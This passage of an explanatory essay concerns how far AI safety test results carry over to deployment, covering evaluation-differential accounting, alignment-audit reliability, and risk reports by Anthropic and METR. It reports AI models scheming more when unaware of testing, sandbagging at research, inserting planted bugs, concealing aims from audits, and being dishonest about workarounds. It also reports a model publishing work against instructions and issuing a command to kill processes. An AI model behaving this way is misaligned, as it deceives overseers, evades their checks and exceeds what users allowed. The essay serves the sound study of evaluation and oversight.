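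This scale is misleading for rare harms. If a failure occurs once per 100,000 uses in the test and ten times per 100,000 in deployment, nED is about −0.01, although the harm is ten times as common. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting the raw difference too, but in this example that is just 0.009 percentage points. For rare failures, the ratio of the two rates is more informative.

They sort claims into four classes according to what survives a documented gap:

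| Class | Typical claim | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | A failure is possible, or a limit that holds because the test was harsher than deployment | The possibility under the observed conditions, or the limit |
| ED-degraded | A failure has a given prevalence | A range or a limit, but not the measured rate |
| ED-inverted | A rate stays below a threshold, when the gap is large enough to cross it | A statement about the test only |
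| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | A weaker claim until better evidence arrives |

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. Experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested suggest a differential of −20 percentage points. The deployment rate is then

$$P_D = P_T - \mathrm{ED} = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25.$$

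The model passes the test but would break the limit in deployment, so the claim is ED-inverted. The normalised differential is about −0.58, a medium-sized effect.

The developer's claim would probably still fail after allowing for sampling error. With 200 independent runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the differential would be about −27 to −13 points, and any value below −5 would reverse the claim. The assumptions behind the 25% figure are much more doubtful.

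The 25% assumes that a model behaves in deployment as it does in a test it doesn't recognise, but nobody in the example has observed deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues are careful about this assumption when they discuss a real case, OpenAI's work with Apollo Research on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert actions but also made the models more aware of their situation, and suppressing their reasoning about being tested brought some of the covert actions back. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore see a risk that the claim is inverted, but don't conclude that it is, partly because a test with that reasoning suppressed still differs from deployment in many ways.

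Tests for scheming consist of tempting situations, and The Evaluation Differential uses the same tasks in both conditions, so the 25% is the failure rate in tempting situations, not in all uses. If only 0.4% of real uses contain such a temptation, a 25% failure rate in those uses means scheming in 0.1% of all uses. The developer's 10% limit could refer to either rate, and the claim is inverted only if the limit refers to tempting situations.

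Monitoring real deployment would avoid the assumption about awareness, but the monitor may miss cases. If it caught 30% of them, a true rate of 25% would be measured as 7.5%, and the developer would appear to have kept its promise. Vishwarupe and colleagues require the same scoring rule in both conditions to prevent such errors. Using the same rule is hard because testers know what temptation a test contains, while a monitor has to find it in live traffic.

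The TRACE audit procedure replays test tasks in reconstructed deployment conditions. Independent raters try to tell the two versions apart, and auditors remove suspected cues one at a time to see which ones change the behaviour. Where real use varies, they repeat the comparison with several versions of deployment. Some tasks exist only as tests and have no sensible deployment version, so the claim stays undetermined.

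Even when a test is a replay, someone has to decide what counts as deployment. A developer deciding alone could choose the version with the smallest gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want independent auditors or the organisations that will use the system to take part in the decision, and they want outsiders to be able to challenge it. They applied their rules only to published accounts of past tests, so nobody yet knows how well TRACE would work in a new audit.

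### Would the assessment catch a misaligned model?

Deciding whether a system is fit to release partly means judging how much harm is acceptable, so no single test can settle it. For the most capable models, developers rely heavily on alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model would pursue harmful aims. Finding no such signs means little if the assessment would have missed a model with those aims. In July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argued for paying attention to assessment reliability, the chance that an assessment would identify a misaligned model as misaligned.

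Let $r$ be this chance and $\pi$ the probability, before the assessment, that the model is misaligned. If the assessment never raises a false alarm, then by Bayes' rule the probability of misalignment after a clean result is

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-\pi r}.$$

Suppose a developer believes there is a 5% chance that a system has a particular safety problem. A clean test result lowers this to about 0.5% if the test had a 90% chance of detecting the problem, but only to about 4% if it had a 20% chance.

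Developers can get some idea of how reliable their audits are by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether their auditors notice. In its latest exercise of this kind, Anthropic trained a model to start putting bugs into code once it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file, and the audit missed this behavior.

Anthropic reports that its audits succeeded in all the earlier exercises, but an automated audit identified only 7 of 10 models that had instructions to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming at research. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent found all three models trained to undermine the company and correctly cleared two harmless ones. With only three such models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% (the lower 95% bound), and the models had not been explicitly trained in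 concealment.

Audits have no single reliability figure because some misaligned models are much easier to find than others. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which harmful aims influence most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which only certain inputs bring out. Auditors have many chances to notice coherent misalignment, unless the model is good at hiding it, but they may never try the inputs that trigger the context-dependent kind.

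### Anthropic's parallel lines of argument

In the April update, Anthropic first considers whether Mythos Preview would attempt a harmful action, and then whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. To answer the first question, it combines the audit with evidence from internal use, checks on the training data and tasks, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly.

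None of this turned up evidence of hidden harmful goals. Anthropic considers three explanations: the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, it hid them, or nothing in the assessment brought them out. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to have hidden such tendencies because its covert abilities are too weak, and that real use inside the company would probably have brought them out. It has "moderate confidence" in the first explanation and rates the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

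Several lines of evidence are much stronger than one if they fail independently. Suppose each of three checks has a 30% chance of missing a misaligned model. If the misses are independent, all three checks will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can conceal its aims well enough to defeat all three, and the checks are otherwise independent, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 11%, even though each check still misses 30% of the time overall. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) identifies this kind of correlation as a central difficulty in assessing overall safety.

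Concealment is the most obvious shared weakness in Anthropic's case. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model is unable to undermine the assessment. METR said it was uncertain about this claim, but it at least mostly agreed with the other three. It worried that the model might have recognised artificial tests, and it noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It also pointed out that Anthropic never specifies how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

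Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* also combines expectations from earlier models and training with the results of the alignment assessment. Some of this evidence is less vulnerable to a model concealing its behavior. For example, checking whether the training tasks reward a model for seeking power doesn't require the model to behave honestly. But experience with earlier models becomes less relevant after a large jump in capability, so Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview. By August, according to The Next Web, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

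Anthropic could measure the reliability of its combined checks more directly by putting deliberately misaligned models through all of them and counting how many pass undetected. Its latest exercise suggests this would be useful, because the audit missed the model with the memory file, but monitoring detected the model's harmful behaviour and training checks flagged the data used to create it.

### What a limited release adds

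A limited release provides real tasks, people and tools, in much larger numbers than most tests. In live use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was dishonest about working around obstacles, or tried to make this harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of its completions. At a rate of 0.0002%, a test would need about 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

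Models sometimes suspect a test during real work, as Hsu and Arnesen found with coding agents, so Anthropic overstates a little when it calls this data "inherently immune" to the problem of test recognition. Employees also make fewer strange or hostile requests than the public would. But with live use, evaluators don't have to guess what deployment looks like, at least for the people who already have access.

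Failures found through real use affect real people. The most serious incidents with Mythos Preview involved early versions that many Anthropic employees were using and that the company had also shared with some outside customers. OpenAI found failures in its long-running model in the same way, and concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. When the model published its contest entry on GitHub against instructions, OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Publishing a good idea did little damage, but if the model had published a password, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

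OpenAI's repaired safeguards also missed a command from the model to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI rated the incident as low severity, though that seems partly due to luck.

The retailer can estimate in advance how many thefts it risks. By the sampling rule $3/n$, to show that thefts are rarer than a given rate, it needs enough chats to include three thefts on average at that rate. A limited release is therefore a reasonable way to bound a failure rate only if the operator can accept about three failures. Fast monitoring reduces the harm, since the retailer can stop after the first theft, but it doesn't help when even one failure would be unacceptable.

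METR says it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is good evidence for keeping a model in service, but a developer doesn't have it at launch. It also covers only the ways people have used the model so far. Anthropic notes that its model with the memory file would do no harm under the company's current pattern of use, but that a new tool could change this. The retailer should therefore treat a major new tool as a new release and start again with a small group of customers.

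### What a report should state

Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend printing the developer's original claim next to the restricted claim that the evidence supports. They also ask for the model version, date, settings, excluded cases and any threshold, which the developer should set in advance. The retailer should add a forecast and a date for checking it.

Suppose it has replayed 3,000 old chats, and in 60 of them the new assistant promised a refund that the policy forbids. Its report could look like this:

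| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | The new assistant rarely promises forbidden refunds |
| Restricted claim | It will do so in fewer than 3% of text-only chats during its first month |
| Matched | Customers' messages, system prompt, filters, refund rules |
| Not matched | Simulated payment service, no photographs, one reply per chat |
| Forecast | 2%, with a 95% sampling interval from 1.5% to 2.5% |
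| Later check | The same grader labels every text-only chat in the first month, and staff check all flagged chats and 300 unflagged ones |
| If the rate exceeds 3% | Return to the old assistant and publish the missed forecast |

The interval covers only sampling error, so the retailer should explain how it thinks the unmatched conditions could change the rate. Leaving out later replies, for example, probably makes the forecast too low, because customers who don't get a refund will ask again. If the retailer can't tell whether a mismatch raises or lowers the rate, it should say so and not present the 3% limit as established.

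The report should also list the changes after which the claim would no longer apply. For the retailer, these would include a new model version, a higher refund limit or permission to send money to a new bank account. Anthropic did something similar when it named the assumptions under which its conclusions about Opus 4.6 would extend to later models. METR wanted it to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards.
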